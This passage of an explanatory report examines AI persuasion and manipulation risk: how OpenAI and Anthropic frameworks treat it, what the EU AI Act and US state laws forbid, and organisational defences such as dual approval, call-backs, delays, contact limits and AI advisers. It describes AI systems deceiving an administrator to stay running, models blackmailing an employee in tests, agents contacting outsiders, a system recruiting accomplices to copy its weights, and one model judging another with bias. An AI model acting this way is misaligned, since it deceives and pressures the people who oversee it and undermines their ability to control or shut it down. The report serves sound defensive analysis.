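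OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a major risk, but the April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the removal the one big change he was definitely not okay with, and pointed out that persuasion was no longer on OpenAI's list of risks to research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

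OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for the other three risks but sets none for manipulation. OpenAI explains that it is still developing an approach and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

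OpenAI's reasoning suits influence campaigns, which need many accounts and leave a record of conversations. It is weaker for a model that needs to persuade only one operator, since a single conversation might do the damage before anyone reviewed it. Monitoring by the developer also can't cover copies that people run on their own machines. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its main framework in August 2026, but the immediate reason was a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks.

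Anthropic has never set a persuasion threshold in its main policy. In a footnote to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it recognised the risk but said the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Neither the February 2026 rewrite nor the updates Anthropic listed up to May added one. The new version does recommend that developers make a strong argument that widely trusted AI systems won't commit sabotage, perhaps including evidence that the systems don't tend to manipulate users. This recommendation addresses the risk of a machine pursuing its own ends more directly than a threshold for election campaigns would.

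Anthropic, like OpenAI, covers manipulation in a separate document written to comply with the law. It says that under this Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, it assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Both companies therefore cover persuasion more explicitly where regulators expect them to than in their voluntary policies. This suggests that regulation has changed the companies' documents but has not yet changed how persuasive their models are.

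### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of AI manipulation outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system breaks the main rule only if it meets all of these tests:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
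2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second rule makes it illegal to exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation if doing so materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. It applies even without a deceptive technique.

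Suppose a man who is behind on his rent asks a lender's chatbot about borrowing €3,000. The chatbot tells him falsely that the offer ends at midnight. He signs without comparing loans, can't keep up the payments and loses his flat. The case probably meets all four tests, and if the chatbot pressed him because he was desperate, it may break the second rule as well. If the chatbot had told him only true things but left out a cheaper loan, the case would be less clear. The lender might still be liable, because European consumer law already treats some misleading omissions as unfair.

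The third test is hard to prove. A comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise only on average, but a court must decide the case of one borrower, who might have taken the loan anyway.

Suppose an AI system asks to be left running for the weekend and falsely tells an administrator that his manager has approved the request, so he agrees. The system has deceived him and changed his decision, but a few euros' worth of electricity is not significant harm. Article 5 would therefore probably not apply unless the system was likely to do something harmful with the extra time. A system could stay below the threshold by asking for a series of small favours over time.

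The company could break the law even if nobody planned the manipulation, because the Act's preamble does not require intent to harm. According to European Commission guidelines, the ban may also cover techniques a system learned from its training data or from human feedback. The legal duty falls on the people who supply or use the system, and the threat of a fine can make them more careful. That threat would influence a system with its own ends only if the consequences affected those ends.

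The Act also imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet those duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation, including attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. The code therefore covers attempts to persuade an engineer who could copy a model or a manager who could approve its request. OpenAI's own definition focuses on elections and public opinion. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a developer is obeying the law, according to the text in Zacherl's online edition. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the underlying rules.

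A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Online advertisers may use personal data to target political messages only if they collected it directly from the person and got separate, explicit consent. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions. These limits probably protect privacy more than they reduce persuasion, because personal data added little to persuasion in most experiments, and a campaign chatbot could comply while still trying to persuade every voter with the same long list of facts.

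Two American state laws took effect on 1 January 2026. Texas forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intention of encouraging people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Because this law depends on a person's intention, it is much less suited than Article 5 to cases where a model learned to manipulate people by accident. As Anthropic explains, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. These include a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Of all these laws' provisions, this one comes closest to Hinton's scenario, but it requires a report only after the event and would not cover a model that used only honest arguments.

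### Signatures, call-backs and delays

Organisations have long had rules to stop one deceived or dishonest employee from causing serious harm. A company may require two people to approve a large payment, or have staff call a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. AI companies use similar rules, and Anthropic says it protects its models with two-party controls. The case for using these rules against a persuasive AI system is based mainly on analogy with fraud prevention and computer security, not on experiments with such systems.

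Approval by two people can help a great deal, depending on how an organisation chooses them. Consider again a system that approaches 100 people, each with a 2 per cent chance of agreeing to help. If it needs one accomplice and nobody raises the alarm, it succeeds 87 per cent of the time. If it needs any two, it still succeeds 60 per cent of the time. But if the organisation divides its staff into 50 fixed pairs, and both members of the same pair must agree, the chance falls to:

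1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.02

This assumes that the two people decide independently. If the second person signs half the time simply because the first already has, the chance rises to 39 per cent:

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.5)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The second approver should therefore look at the evidence without first reading the system's case or the first approver's summary of it. Requiring each approver to write down reasons that colleagues will see may also help. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. With three of the models, promotion moved private beliefs substantially but raised the share who would post in favour by less than 9 percentage points. People may be more cautious about what they will defend in public than about what they believe. The experiment didn't involve workplace decisions, so this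 is only weak evidence about approvers.

Confirming a claim through a separate channel works against falsehoods that someone else can check. If a system tells the administrator that his manager approved its request, he can phone the manager. The channel has to be outside the system's control, since a number or link the system supplied might lead back to it. A phone call won't help if the manager really did approve the request, perhaps because the system had already persuaded her.

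Delay gives people time to make these checks. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they suspect fraud. The persuasive effect will hardly have faded by then, but a delay could defeat a system that approached all 100 people at once. Reports from those who refused would arrive while the accomplice's request to copy the model was still waiting. An organisation would have to apply the delay to every request of that kind, because an exception for emergencies would give the system a reason to invent an emergency. Some emergencies are real, though, and delaying a security fix for a day could do more harm than a manipulative request. People should also be able to switch a system off without delay or a second signature.

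### What a system can see and whom it can contact

Limiting a system's access to private data would help keep it from learning secrets, but would do less to weaken its ordinary arguments. In the blackmail tests, models could threaten an employee only because they had read about his affair. A system that schedules maintenance doesn't need to read its administrator's email, but an email assistant can't work without reading email, so the limit is least practical for the systems that learn the most about people.

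Simulations and incidents give some support for limiting whom an AI agent can contact. In Lynch and colleagues' simulation, software blocked Claude's message to outside auditors, but Claude could still turn to Jenny, the junior researcher. In AISI's cyber security test, agents with internet access could research and approach a real maintainer. A list of approved contacts would have prevented this if software outside the model had enforced it, whereas an instruction to leave strangers alone would have worked only if the agent obeyed.

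### An adviser for the listener

Listeners could also use their own AI systems to follow the conversation, look for missing facts and quickly check the dozens of claims that a person has no time to look up.

The corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments are encouraging, and so are Smith and colleagues' notes on a manipulative chatbot's replies. But the model making the corrections had information that another model had misled the listener, and the notes drew on the chatbot's own plan.

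An adviser without that information would raise false alarms. Suppose that one conversation in 100 has a hidden aim, and that the adviser detects 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. The share of its warnings that are right is:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

People would soon learn to ignore an adviser whose warnings were wrong six times out of seven. If the adviser checked only unusual requests, such as those for more access or secrecy, and one in five of these served a hidden aim, about 82 per cent of its warnings would be right.

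The adviser might also serve someone other than the listener. A shop could supply one that doesn't scrutinize the shop's own products. If the adviser is a copy of the model it is checking, it may share that model's aims. Claude Opus 4.8 gave slanted verdicts on another AI system, so it may not be safe to assume that one model will judge another impartially. An adviser from a different developer would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar text could share some faults. The listener would also be relying on a second persuasive machine, and would need some way to check its evidence.

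### How each defence fares against each adversary

The table applies where the listener or his organisation controls the approval rules and chooses the adviser. An open model is one that anybody can download and alter.

| Defence | What supports it | Hostile deployer | Open model, retrained | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be accurate | Experiment | Fails, because the deployer can leave it out | Fails | Weak, because it needs the model's obedience |
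| Truthfulness trained into the model | Experiment with GPT-5.2 | Often works | Fails if retraining removes it | Uncertain, because the training may have gone wrong |
| Slower, shorter replies | Experiment | Works if the developer enforces it | Fails | Removes the lead over experts, but not the skill |
| Monitoring by the developer | Experience with influence campaigns | Works until the deployer changes supplier | Fails | Helps if the model can't hide its aim |
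| Legal bans and fines | Little evidence of effect so far | Works if courts can reach the deployer | Weak, because users are hard to trace | Indirect, through the company's caution |
| Two approvers, call-backs, delay | Fraud prevention | Works | Works | Works if the system can't alter the process |
| Limits on data and contacts | Simulations and computer security | Fails if the deployer sets them | Fails if the attacker runs the model | Works if outside software enforces them |
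| AI adviser | Experiments with better-informed defenders | Promising | Promising | Doubtful if the adviser shares the model's aims |

Open models are the hardest case for developers and regulators. The experiments with a small Llama model suggested that an attacker may not need the best system available. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may let people remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the released copies, so the most dependable defences against such a model are those on the listener's side.

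Approval rules are the best of these for an AI company or any other organisation where one decision could do great harm. Nobody has to work out whether the adversary is a criminal or the machine, or win an argument with it. But the rules protect only the decisions an organisation has thought to cover, and people have to keep following them even after months of harmless requests.

Safeguards that depend on a second approver are much less useful to someone who is alone at home talking to a romance scammer's chatbot and may have promised to keep the relationship secret. A bank may be the first outsider to learn that anything is wrong, and only when the victim tries to send the money.
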